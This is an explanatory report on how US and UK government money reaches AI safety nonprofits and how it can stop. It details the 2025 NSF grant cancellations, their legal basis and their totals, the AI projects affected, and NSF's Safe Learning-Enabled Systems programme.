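# Political risk in government money for AI safety nonprofits: the 2025 US grant cancellations and the renamed AI safety institutes

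## How does government money reach AI safety organisations, and how can it stop?

For an organisation that depends on grants, political risk is the chance of losing money or access because a government's priorities change, even when the organisation's work is good. In 2025 the US government cancelled thousands of research grants partway through. That same year, the United States and the United Kingdom each dropped "safety" from the name of the public institute they had announced in 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI, though the British institute's budget grew afterwards.

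AI safety nonprofits are independent organisations that work mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, through research, policy work or testing models for dangerous abilities. A few private donors supply most of the field's funds, and a nonprofit with one large donor can lose nearly all its income if that donor changes its mind. A government award is therefore attractive as a second source of income. Governments can also offer things that most donors cannot, such as early access to unreleased models and a chance to be heard by the people who write the rules.

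### The forms that support takes

Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire goods or services for the government's own benefit. When it mainly wants to support a public purpose that a law authorises, it uses a cooperative agreement if it expects "substantial involvement" in the work, and a grant if it does not.

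Suppose a nonprofit wants to study why language models deceive their users. Under a grant, it would follow its own research plan. Under a cooperative agreement, agency staff might help choose the models and design the tests. If the agency wanted results on one particular model for its own use, it would buy them under a contract. The line between contracts and the other two forms is not strict, because the law also lets an agency use a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a specific instance. The form matters to the nonprofit because it affects how the government may end the award and where the two sides can take a dispute about it.

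Some government money reaches nonprofits through subawards, in which the holder of a federal award, such as a university, pays another organisation to carry out part of the project. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reproduces the federal definition in its guidance. For awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, NSF must authorise the subaward, and some terms of the university's award also apply to the nonprofit. These rules are in *Chapter VII* (2024), the part of NSF's grants manual on running an award. eCFR's *Requirements for pass-through entities* also requires the university, among other duties, to check that the government has not barred the nonprofit from federal funds.

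As a subrecipient, the nonprofit has no direct legal relationship with the federal agency, under a federal rule that OpenGrants quotes in *Managing the Award*. So if NSF ends the university's award, the nonprofit's share most likely ends too, and the nonprofit has to take its complaint to the university, even though the university did nothing wrong.

Other agreements provide no money. In the United States, these are usually cooperative research and development agreements, which let a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and facilities with an outside partner but not pay it. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute formed a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits on these terms. A government that loses interest can let this kind of access lapse without the change appearing in budget figures.

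### One American grant, from Congress to the payroll

Suppose NSF gives a safety nonprofit $900,000 over three years. The money starts as part of a budget request. Agencies and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, start preparing the request about 18 months before the fiscal year begins (Congressional Research Service, *The Executive Budget Process*, 2025). OMB can change what NSF asks for. The president then sends the request to Congress, which is free to ignore it.

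Congress provides the money through a law called an appropriation. It usually gives agencies lump sums for broad purposes and does not pick the grantees, so the law that funds a nonprofit's grant does not name the nonprofit and probably does not mention AI safety. This leaves agencies wide discretion. Unless a statute forbids it, an agency can even move money from one programme to another within the same account, though it may have to notify Congress first.

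Before the agency can spend the appropriation, OMB must apportion it, releasing the money in portions, generally by quarter or by project. OMB can attach footnotes that hold back a sum until a stated event occurs, such as an action by the agency. Apportionment therefore lets the White House slow a programme without cancelling anything. For part of 2025, OMB kept these decisions off the public website where Congress had required it to post them.

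The nonprofit's proposal competes with many others. In its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* (2024), NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals in fiscal year 2024 and make about 12,900 awards. A programme officer, a scientist or engineer who manages a funding area, usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its likely benefit to society. The programme officer then recommends a decision to a division director, who normally gives the final scientific approval. The process can take six months.

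Neither of these people can commit money; only a grants and agreements officer can, after a check of the applicant's finances and of the policy implications, according to the 2023 edition of NSF's *Chapter III*. The check generally takes up to 30 days, and may take longer for an organisation that has not held an NSF award in the past five years, which would describe many young nonprofits. A team that hires people after an encouraging call with a programme officer does so at its own risk.

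In August 2025, President Trump ordered each agency to designate a senior appointee to review new discretionary grant calls and awards for consistency with agency priorities and the national interest (*Grant Slam*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2025).

Once the grants officer signs, the government has an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay. The amount depends on the type of grant. Under what NSF calls a standard grant, it commits the full $900,000 for the whole period at the start. Under a continuing grant, it commits money for an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to support the later years if funds are available and the results are good enough. The nonprofit would then begin with perhaps $300,000 and a statement of intent for the other $600,000. In *Chapter VI*, NSF undertakes to make every attempt to honour such commitments and calls reductions rare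 unless a budget year goes badly wrong.

The outlay, or actual payment, comes last and in stages. NSF awards normally reimburse costs, so the nonprofit draws money as it incurs salary and computing costs, up to the award total.

This is why the size of a cancelled award is a poor measure of the loss. If the nonprofit spends an even $25,000 a month and NSF ends the grant after 15 months, it has received $375,000 and loses the remaining $525,000. With a continuing grant in yearly instalments, the nonprofit's budget is short by the same $525,000, but the government had formally committed only $225,000 of that and intended to provide the other $300,000 later.

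### The British route

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury does much of what Congress and OMB do in the United States. It sets each department's budget for several years at a spending review. The Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) can revise those plans at the Budget, the yearly statement on tax and spending. Parliament must still approve the money each year, but a government with a majority can expect to win the vote.

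The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then divides its share between UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the public research councils, and the department's own units, including the UK AI Security Institute. These bodies publish grant calls, reviewers assess the applications, and officials sign the grant agreements.

A budget that covers several years lets a British programme plan further ahead than an annual appropriation would. But ministers who change their minds do not face a separately elected legislature with its own spending priorities. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a US president must ask Congress to cancel an appropriation permanently.

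### Five ways the money can stop

Government money can stop through termination, suspension, non-renewal, a lack of new awards, or a change of priorities that makes the work ineligible for new money. The terms of an award can give a grantee partial protection against termination and suspension. They do not protect against the other three, because the grantee has no promise to enforce.

Termination is the permanent ending of an award before its planned end date. *Chapter XII* of NSF's guide allows it for broken terms, for research misconduct, by mutual consent and, as far as the law permits, when an award no longer serves the agency's priorities. NSF relied on that last ground in 2025. Good award terms can narrow the grounds, require notice and make the government pay for winding down. NSF's standard terms do some of this, since the agency normally warns a recipient first and may pay for costs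 after termination that the recipient could not reasonably avoid.

NSF normally gives notice before terminating an award, but it reserves the right to terminate without notice when it believes this is reasonable to protect the government's interests. *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* (Coon and Hagen, 2025), addressed to colleagues at the University of Minnesota, reports that NSF ended six awards there with immediate effect in April 2025 and that the university had 30 days to account for its costs. In guidance for grantees that summer, NSF (2025) wrote that final costs should date from before the termination, which is stricter than its own manual. It also refused to hear appeals, reasoning that there was nothing to dispute because it had not accused anyone of a deficiency. Under that reasoning, a grantee who had broken the rules would have had a better claim to a review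 than one who had done nothing wrong.

The government can also change the terms of its grants. The August 2025 order requires agencies to include termination for convenience clauses in all federal grants, including existing ones to the extent the law permits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order Requires Enhanced Oversight, Termination for Convenience Clauses*. These clauses let the government end an award even if the recipient is not at fault. They have long been standard in procurement contracts, where the contractor can usually claim a settlement for work done and the cost of stopping. A nonprofit with a subaward from a university can try to negotiate a similar settlement, but the university may then have to pay it from its own funds.

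A suspension is a stop on payments that the agency describes as temporary. NSF's manual sets a normal maximum of 60 days, which is meant for recipients who have a fault to correct. During a suspension, NSF covers new costs only if the notice allows them or the recipient could not reasonably avoid them. A university can absorb this, but a nonprofit of eight people with two months' reserves may have to lay off its team before anyone decides whether the grant survives. Grant terms that set a firm end date for suspensions and keep salaries payable would remove most of this danger, if an agency agreed to them. If a suspension lasts long enough, the money can also expire before it is spent, because federal funds lapse five fiscal years after the period for committing them closes, and extending the grant does not extend that limit.

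Government money can stop without anyone deciding to withdraw it. When a three-year NSF grant ends, the nonprofit has to compete again, because NSF treats a renewal as a separate award with its own period of performance. Money left over from the old grant generally cannot move into the new one. With a continuing grant, NSF gives each yearly instalment priority over new proposals, but only within the grant's planned length.

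A drop in new awards is harder to notice than a cancelled grant. An agency can delay a call for proposals or make fewer awards from it, and the president can temporarily withhold appropriated funds. No grantee receives a letter, so nobody has an obvious decision to challenge. NSF describes its support as discretionary, and applicants have no right to a grant however good their reviews are. This is the main risk for a nonprofit founded last year, because it has no existing award to lose.

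A funder can change its priorities and stop supporting a subject while the programme around it stays open and funded. After NSF issued a new statement of priorities in April 2025, it began returning proposals that did not fit, including some that outside experts had already reviewed in writing, under a procedure called "return without review". It also stopped supporting research aimed at combating misinformation if it believed the results could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech, and it ended existing awards in that area.

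Artificial intelligence, however, is on NSF's list of administration priorities. A safety nonprofit cannot judge its exposure from its field alone, because NSF might send a team's proposal on making models more reliable to reviewers but return the same team's proposal on AI-written misinformation without review.

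## How did the National Science Foundation cancel more than 1,700 grants in 2025?

By 21 May 2025, less than five weeks after its first round, NSF had cancelled 1,752 grants. It needed no new law because its standard grant terms already contained a clause on agency priorities. On 18 April, it published a statement of priorities that many of its existing grants did not fit. Staff found grants to cancel largely by searching for keywords, and people outside the agency suggested others.

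### From the executive orders to the cancellation letters

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which try to widen access to jobs and education for under-represented groups. One directed agencies to terminate "equity-related" grants, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Ctrl+F*. Another order, signed on 20 January, aimed to end what Trump called federal censorship of speech, including online. NSF later cited that order to explain why it would stop supporting work against misinformation.

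In January, the administration tried to freeze payments on NSF's existing awards, but a court lifted the freeze with a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can impose before hearing the full case. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times article *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* that the court also barred NSF from terminating active awards in order to comply with the executive orders. When NSF began cancelling grants in April, it cited its own priorities instead of the executive orders and maintained that it was not violating the restraining order. NSF declined to comment when the newspaper asked why the cancellations were legal.

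The search for grants to cut had started well before April. In October 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, released a report listing 3,483 "questionable projects" with NSF funding, which his investigators believed promoted either DEI or what they called neo-Marxist propaganda. In February 2025 NSF itself reviewed awards that contained words related to DEI. On 16 April the magazine *Science* reported that NSF had frozen all new research grants on the orders of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had set up in January. NSF would not confirm the freeze.

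Two days later, on Good Friday, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued the statement of priorities. NSF would still judge research by its intellectual merit and broader impacts, but efforts to bring more people into science now had to create opportunities for all Americans. Projects whose impact was limited to subgroups sharing a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex, did not "effectuate NSF priorities". The termination clause uses the same verb, so a project that failed the new statement also met the clause's condition for ending an award. NSF made an exception for studies in which the characteristic is intrinsic to the research question, as it can be in human physiology. It applied its guidance on participation to current awards as well as future ones.

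The notices went out the same day. Terrell Morton, who studies the experiences of Black students in science at the University of Illinois Chicago, lost two grants that had appeared in Cruz's report. He told Miller and Zimmer that he had expected the terminations, but not an official notice late on Good Friday.

DOGE announced on X that NSF had cancelled 402 "wasteful" DEI grants and saved $233 million. But the batch also included work on misinformation and deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), and at least one project on AI literacy.

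*National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants* (Doyle, 2025) reported that NSF announced another 701 terminations on 25 April. NSF then posted a list of all the grants it had terminated as of 21 May, which COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* puts at 1,752 grants and $1.4 billion. If the three counts are comparable, NSF ended about 650 more grants in the four weeks after the 25 April announcement.

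Just under half of the grants on the list, 839, came from NSF's directorate for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They were worth $888 million, or 65% of the total. The directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences lost 320 grants worth $91 million. The average education grant on the list was worth a little over $1 million, compared with about $284,000 for the average social science grant. All the other directorates together lost 593 grants worth roughly $400 million.

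NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025, according to *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026). Terminations slowed after the spring, and Ross did not detect another outright termination until May 2026.

### The clause that NSF used

The clause is in section 200.340 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where OMB keeps the rules that apply to grants from all agencies. OMB revised the section in 2020. The revision took effect on 13 August, while most of that year's other changes to the grant rules took effect in November, according to OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020). NSF then updated its own grant terms to emphasise the new ground for termination.

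The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023) allowed an agency to end an award, to the extent the law permitted, "if an award no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". OMB has since reworded the section. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, allows an agency to end an award "pursuant to the terms and conditions" of that award, and those terms may include the same ground. The agency must also state every termination provision clearly and unambiguously in the award.

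Under the older wording, an agency could argue that the regulation itself gave it the power, but the newer wording requires the power to be in the award's own terms. A grantee whose award omits the priorities ground would therefore have a good argument that the agency cannot use it.

Most NSF grantees did not have that argument, because Article 32 of the general conditions that NSF issued in May 2024 lists the priorities ground in nearly the same words as the older regulation. According to NSF's *Award Terms and Conditions*, these conditions apply to grants issued since 1 October 2024, including grants to nonprofits. According to MIT's *Grant General Conditions GC-1 Now Used as Terms for Most NSF Grants*, they also apply to older grants that have received a funding amendment since that date, but not to cooperative agreements. A nonprofit's exposure therefore depends partly on which set of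 terms governs its award.

A university can also use the priorities ground to end a nonprofit's subaward, if the subaward's terms include it.

The clause does not define "agency priorities", and the legal dispute centres on this omission. On a narrow reading, an agency may end an award that has stopped serving the purposes for which the agency made it, for instance because the project has drifted. On a broad reading, the agency may change its priorities and then end every award that no longer fits them. The words "no longer" are compatible with both readings, and NSF acted on the broad one.

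Critics also pointed to the condition that a termination must be lawful. Scott Delaney, a Harvard epidemiologist and former attorney, told Miller and Zimmer that Congress had passed laws requiring NSF to conduct research on specific topics and in specific ways. One possible example is the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which requires NSF to support activities that expand the participation of women and other under-represented groups in STEM. An agency can choose among priorities that Congress has left open, but it has a much weaker case for dropping one that Congress has written into law. On 17 July 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration had no authority to cancel existing grants because they did not match the president's new priorities.

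### What a cancelled grantee could still claim

NSF emailed a termination notice to the grantee's research office, then amended the award to end on the termination date. To be reimbursed for money it had spent by that date but not yet drawn from the award, the grantee had to send NSF a progress summary and an itemised ledger within 30 days of termination.

After NSF approved the ledger, it made one final payment and allowed no later adjustments. A supplier's June invoice for work done in March would therefore have come too late unless the grantee had already included the cost in the ledger. NSF also waived the usual annual and final reports, which saved the grantee work but meant that nobody had to write up the project's findings.

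NSF's general conditions also allowed a grantee to request a review by writing to the head of NSF's grants division within 30 days, setting out its position in full. This applied to all terminations except those by mutual agreement. But NSF had some room to refuse, because under the conditions a termination "may be subject to review", which is weaker than a right to one. The termination stayed in force until the review ended, so even a successful request would not have kept a team employed in the meantime.

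The cancellations did not leave grantees with a negative record in SAM.gov, the government's database of award recipients. Federal rules require an agency to report a termination there when the recipient has materially broken the terms of the award, but not when the agency ended the award because its priorities changed.

### How NSF chose which grants to cancel

NSF described its method in July 2026, in a lawsuit by researchers at the University of California. It said it had taken its search terms from Cruz's report, used an internal search tool to find grants that contained them, and chosen which to cancel "using general criteria" instead of assessing each grant. It notified recipients by form letter. It also said it had not considered what each researcher would lose or moved the money to other projects.

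Cruz's report used hundreds of terms. Some, such as "hate speech", point fairly clearly to a subject. Higher Ed Dive reported, including in its later article *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding*, that others, such as "biases", "historically", "institutional" and "minority", are ordinary words in many kinds of research. A statistician who corrects biases in a dataset uses one of the terms without studying prejudice. Democrats on the House science committee had already made this complaint in April 2025, when they pointed out that Cruz's staff had treated "biodiversity" as a sign of DEI.

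Nobody outside NSF can tell how often the search caught the wrong grant, because NSF gave the court a list of cancelled grants without linking them to search terms. It also mentioned a set of terms related to misinformation but did not list them. The filings cover only grants at the University of California, so they do not prove that NSF used the same process everywhere, though it probably did. Noam Ross, who runs a database of cancelled grants, said in April 2025 that many of the first awards in it were also on Cruz's list, and those came from researchers around the country.

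Meanwhile, NSF told researchers that there was no list of words for them to avoid. That answer was strictly about new proposals, and researchers reading it were unlikely to guess that NSF had searched existing grants for words on a senator's list.

Some names came from outside NSF. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes two sets of NSF emails and messages from April and May 2025. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often challenges the Trump administration in court, obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Most involve Zachary Terrell, one of several people with ties to DOGE who arrived at NSF around April 2025.

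On 16 April, two days before the statement of priorities, NSF's chief operating officer, Karen Marrongelle, asked which awards Terrell and his colleague Luke Farritor had identified, so that staff could make sure they were on the termination list. Brian Stone, then NSF's chief of staff and later its acting director, sent them and said the two men had picked them on their first day. That was probably too little time to weigh the grants' scientific value.

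A week later Terrell supplied what Marrongelle called the first list of grants he wanted NSF to terminate. She noticed that many were from programmes Congress had required NSF to run. On the same day, Jason Bossie, an official in the awards management office, told a colleague that DOGE's representative had identified 500 awards. Staff were comparing these with 406 terminations NSF had already issued and another 782 awards under review by "OD" (probably the Office of the Director). Two days later, NSF announced its 701 terminations. It is unclear from the messages how many of the 701 came from Terrell.

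The White House and the state of Florida also sent lists of grants. "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated," Terrell wrote on 19 May, and he added some grants that he thought NSF had not yet ended. Three days earlier, an adviser to Florida's governor had emailed a table of grants to the Department of Homeland Security. The table reached Terrell, who forwarded it to NSF and asked staff to cancel any grants that were still active. An employee found that two of the 12 NSF awards in the table were not on the agency's lists of terminated grants. FedScoop does not report what happened to those two.

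Under NSF's conditions, only its grants and agreements officers can terminate a grant, so the formal decision stayed inside the agency. But in the exchanges that FedScoop quotes, staff mostly checked whether a grant was still active or already on another list. Only Marrongelle's remark about Congress suggests that anyone questioned whether a grant belonged on the list. NSF blacked out the White House list and other passages before releasing the records, so a fuller set might contain more objections.

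Democracy Forward and George Whitesides, a Democratic member of a House committee, argued that the messages contradicted Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios had told the committee in July 2026 that the White House was not involved in deciding which proposals received NSF funding. The White House replied that he had been speaking only for his own office. It also defended DOGE, saying that DOGE had given agencies guidance on past grants in line with the president's order on DEI. NSF declined to comment, and Terrell did not respond.

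Kratsios's statement may have been literally accurate, because it was about which proposals get funding, while the White House list was about which grants to end. But NSF's expert review of proposals did not protect grantees from people who later chose grants to terminate.

NSF said publicly in 2025 that it had to spend taxpayers' money efficiently and could not fund awards that did not match its priorities. The efficiency argument is hard to accept given the July 2026 filings, in which NSF told the court that it had neither assessed the grants one by one nor spent the money on other projects. An agency that wanted better value would presumably have compared what each project had left to deliver with what the same money could do elsewhere.

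In the same filings, NSF and four other agencies admitted that they had chosen to cancel grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to Chambers' *UC Researcher Plaintiffs File for Class Certification and Summary Judgment*. That account comes from the researchers' lawyers, but Higher Ed Dive quotes the same words from the court documents. The agencies agreed to these statements in place of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over its evidence. The government contends that the selection was lawful. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment bars an agency from considering the viewpoints that research projects promote when it grants or terminates their funding.

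### Why the totals differ

Reported totals for the NSF cuts range from about $760 million to $1.4 billion, and from about 1,550 to almost 2,000 grants. Most of these figures can be correct at once, because they measure different things on different dates.

The largest gap is between an award's full value and its unspent balance, the part NSF had not yet paid out when it ended the award. The $1.4 billion total for NSF's May 2025 list counts full values. Grant Witness, an independent database that Ross and Delaney launched in March 2025 as Grant Watch, also tracks unspent balances. Its organisers collect reports from researchers, court filings and official lists, and check them against the government's award numbers and spending database (*A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*, Physics Today, 2025).

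The bird-feeding study that Doyle reported makes the difference concrete. NSF had awarded $1.5 million to Ashley Dayer of Virginia Tech for research with thousands of volunteers who feed birds, and it cancelled the grant on 18 April. By then, she said, the team had spent over a million dollars on designing the study and collecting data. If all of that came from the grant, the two measures are:

- full value: $1.5 million
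- unspent balance: $1.5 million minus more than $1 million, so less than $500,000

The same cancellation therefore adds three times as much to one total as to the other. The government could save less than $500,000, which is also the most that Dayer's team lost in cash. The scientific loss was larger, because the team had gathered its data and now had no money to analyse it. Dayer said there was "nothing efficient about this". DOGE described the $233 million from the first round as savings, but if it was adding up full grant values, the true saving was smaller.

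Dayer's project was further along than most. On 29 August 2025 Grant Witness listed 1,552 cancelled NSF grants with about $860 million unspent, an average of roughly $550,000 each. The grants on NSF's list in May had an average full value of about $800,000. The two lists do not contain exactly the same grants, but the comparison suggests that a typical project lost well over half its money.

The totals also change when grants are reinstated. In August 2025 the database listed another 417 grants as "possibly reinstated" after court orders, appeals or settlements between universities and the government. Ross's team keeps that label on a grant until it has proof that payments have resumed.

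Reinstatement also makes the loss harder to measure. If researchers get a grant back and resume spending, its unspent balance falls, so someone who looked it up a year later would underestimate what they had lost on the day of the termination. In June 2026 Grant Witness began to freeze each grant's unspent balance at its first disruption (Scott, 2026, *NSF grant data update*). On that basis, the NSF grants that were still terminated had $762 million unspent. If a court had restored Dayer's grant, it would no longer count towards that figure, but the database would still record the original loss.

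Other totals depend on which grants are counted. In September 2025 a judge declined to block the cancellation of more than 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, according to The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (2025). In January 2026 the journal *Nature* counted 1,996 cancelled or suspended NSF grants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here are all the ways that Trump has tried to kill U.S. science research* (2026). That is close to Grant Witness's August 2025 count, which comes to 1,969 when its cancelled and possibly reinstated grants are added together.

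| Source of the count | Date | NSF grants | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE, in Miller and Zimmer | 18 April 2025 | 402 | $233 million | First round, by DOGE's own count |
| NSF's list, in COSSA | 21 May 2025 | 1,752 | $1.4 billion | Full value of terminated grants |
| Grant Witness, in Physics Today | 29 August 2025 | 1,552 | About $860 million | Unspent balances, leaving out 417 possible reinstatements |
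| The Guardian | September 2025 | Over 1,600 | Over $1 billion | Grants that a judge declined to protect |
| *Nature*, in the Los Angeles Times | January 2026 | 1,996 | Not given | All grants cancelled or suspended |
| Grant Witness, in Scott | June 2026 | Not given | $762 million | Unspent balances of grants still terminated |

Grant Witness relies on government financial data that arrives late, and volunteers do most of the work. Its founders also want the money back. Delaney lost his own grants in May 2025, when the administration cancelled all National Institutes of Health funding to Harvard, and Ross describes the project's aim as supporting advocacy and lawsuits. Its records can be checked against the government's, though, and have served as evidence in five lawsuits. A more serious problem is that Grant Witness may well be missing some indefinite suspensions. These don't count as final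 actions, so they never appear in the public records it uses, and it learns of them only if a researcher or journalist reports them.

### Cuts at other science funders

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, cut more grants than NSF did. *Nature* counted 5,844 that NIH had cancelled or suspended, almost three times the NSF figure. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* used Grant Witness data and counted more than 3,800 grants across both agencies, with about $3 billion unspent. Its count is probably lower because it left out many grants that had already been restored. The largest NIH loss was $77 million in frozen support for a cancer centre at Northwestern University, while the largest at NSF was $9 million. NIH also searched for keywords, and in some cases it told the court which keyword had led to the cancellation.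 It ended an $800,000 grant on health among older gay men because the title contained "structural racism", then reinstated it after court orders. It also cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including some on how false claims undermine cancer treatment, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025).

The Department of Energy used a different test when it ended 284 grants in October 2025. All but one had a recipient or a place of work in a state that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. The department spared 340 others on the same cancellation list that had ties to states that voted for Trump or had a Republican senator. In the University of California case, it accepted that it had chosen the grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". Its press secretary later called that a misrepresentation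 of the filing and denied that politics had played any part, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump admin canceled energy research grants tied to blue states*, which retells a New York Times report. If the filing is right, those grantees could not have protected their grants by changing the subject or wording.

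## Which AI research lost its grants, and which gained?

AI research made up a small part of what NSF cancelled in 2025. The AI projects reporters identified were mostly about how people deal with AI, such as how they spot faked videos or how students learn about the technology. Nobody appears to have reported the cancellation of a grant for technical AI safety research, but NSF funded so little of that work that those grants could have been spared by chance. In July 2025 the White House called for more research on some safety problems, but the new AI money NSF has announced since then is mainly for education, datasets and cybersecurity training.

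### How much of the cutting fell on computer science

NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering funds much of the agency's AI work, so it is the simplest stand-in for AI research. By 25 April 2025 it had lost 85 grants worth $44.6 million, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*. The data analyst Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, counted 1,041 cancelled grants worth $613 million in the same database at about that time. Computing accounted for 8% of the grants and 7% of the money. The dollar figures cover only what NSF had already obligated, not later instalments of continuing grants.

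That snapshot also has about 710 fewer grants than NSF's official list of 21 May, which has 1,752. COSSA's summary of the list gives no separate figure for computing, but groups it with other directorates that together lost 593 grants. In April, computing had 85 of the 357 cancelled grants in that group, or about 24%. If that share held, computing had lost roughly 140 grants by 21 May.

Another 65 computing grants followed in the summer, when the government suspended 280 NSF grants at the University of California, Los Angeles (Shan 2025, *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, Grant Witness). That brings the total to roughly 200 computing grants, or a tenth of all the grants NSF had cancelled or suspended by August 2025. This estimate includes some grants that researchers have since recovered. Scott's June 2026 total for grants still terminated covers all fields together,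 with no separate figure for computing.

The UCLA suspensions fell on very different research from the April cancellations:

| Directorate | Cancelled nationwide, April 2025 (Thimons) | Suspended at UCLA, summer 2025 (Shan) |
|---|---|---|
| STEM education | 416 (40%) | 3 (1%) |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 266 (26%) | 22 (8%) |
| Computer and information science | 85 (8%) | 65 (23%) |
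| Mathematical and physical sciences | 30 (3%) | 76 (27%) |
| All directorates | 1,041 | 280 |

In April NSF chose which grants to cancel largely by subject, and computing lost relatively little. At UCLA the government's complaints were about the university, so it suspended grants regardless of subject. Six of the suspended grants came from Robust Intelligence, an NSF programme that funds AI research generally, not only work on robustness. Another six came from a programme on secure and trustworthy computing.

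In April 2026, NSF also suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers were baffled and said they had received none. Ross found that the grants covered a wide range of topics, and suspects that NSF was targeting a university system whose researchers had beaten the agency in court. If he is right, a safety team there could not have protected its grant by avoiding sensitive subjects.

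The losses were modest compared with NSF's spending on AI. GovCIO Media reported that the agency put over $800 million into AI-related work in fiscal year 2023, including about 500 new projects. The 85 grants cancelled in April were worth less than 6% of that amount, even if all of them were for AI. At the same average size, 200 grants would be worth a little over $100 million, or about an eighth of that year's AI spending. Neither comparison includes AI projects that other directorates funded.

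### The AI projects that NSF cancelled

One cancelled grant, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was for a tool to detect AI-fabricated videos and photos, according to The New York Times. The Associated Press reported that other cancelled projects included efforts to help people recognise deepfakes and a computer scientist's study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information (*Federal science cuts roil university labs*, IBJ). Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant on AI literacy, according to a New York Times article on the first round of cancellations (2025).

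Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was developing a curriculum on AI literacy. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order promoting AI education for young people. Metaxa's grant ended three days later. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, counted at least two cancelled studies on improving AI education. It quoted Metaxa as saying there was "something especially offensive" about the order in light of the cancellation.

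NSF said it was cancelling grants that no longer served its priorities, yet Metaxa's project involved AI education, which the president had just made a priority. NSF most likely chose grants by looking for disfavoured content, without checking whether a project also served something the administration wanted. The order on AI education may also have come too late to affect a list that staff were already compiling. In either case, the grantee had no chance to point out that the project fit the president's priority before the award ended.

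The deepfake projects are a harder case because they could fall under NSF's ban on funding some work against misinformation. A detector identifies synthetic video without removing it or judging whether the opinion in it is acceptable. But a platform or an official could use a detector to decide what to take down, which is the kind of use the administration objected to. Because NSF did not assess the grants one by one, it never had to say whether a tool for detecting fabricated images raised that danger.

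Diversity and misinformation, the two subjects that caused grantees the most trouble, account for many of the cancelled computing grants, but perhaps not all. Of the 85 computing grants in the April data, 29 (34%) were on Senator Cruz's list, compared with 45% of cancelled grants in general. Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025) searched a larger set of 1,986 terminations for words related to diversity and flagged 57% of the computing grants, compared with 68% of the whole set. Their set runs into July, so it probably includes the UCLA suspensions, which would lower the computing figure. Like NSF's own keyword search, theirs can flag the wrong grants.

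These figures do not show how many independent nonprofits lost grants for AI research. The three AI grants above with named holders were all held by universities (Rochester, Colorado and Pennsylvania). The ten organisations that lost the most money in April were also all universities, led by Colorado Boulder, which lost 21 grants worth $17.2 million. Tarar and colleagues sorted grant holders by matching them to a federal database of colleges, which left nonprofits in an "Unknown" category with independent laboratories and federal research centres. A nonprofit with a subaward from one of the universities would not be listed as a grant holder.

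An AI safety nonprofit's subject matter still suggests how much its grants are at risk. An organisation that studies AI-written propaganda, or how a model treats different groups of people, works on subjects that NSF was looking for when it cancelled grants. A team that tries to prove mathematically that a controller will not crash a drone is outside those subjects, although its abstract could still contain one of the ordinary words on Cruz's list.

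### What happened to NSF's AI safety programme

NSF's clearest commitment to AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it opened in February 2023. Learning-enabled systems rely on machine learning, and include self-driving cars and chatbots. NSF wanted research on making these systems withstand extreme events and on monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. Applicants had to state a precise safety guarantee and provide rigorous evidence for it, through mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. This approach covers part of what people now call AI safety. It suits robots and vehicles better than language models, because nobody can yet write down a complete definition of safe behaviour for a language model.

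Private donors paid for part of the programme. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an entry in a commercial database of federal funding, lists a planned total of $20 million for the programme. If both figures are right, the donors covered about a quarter.

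In its first year the programme awarded $10.9 million. The money went to 11 projects, including one at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the university's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab. That is about $1 million per project, roughly twice the average computing grant that NSF cancelled in April 2025.

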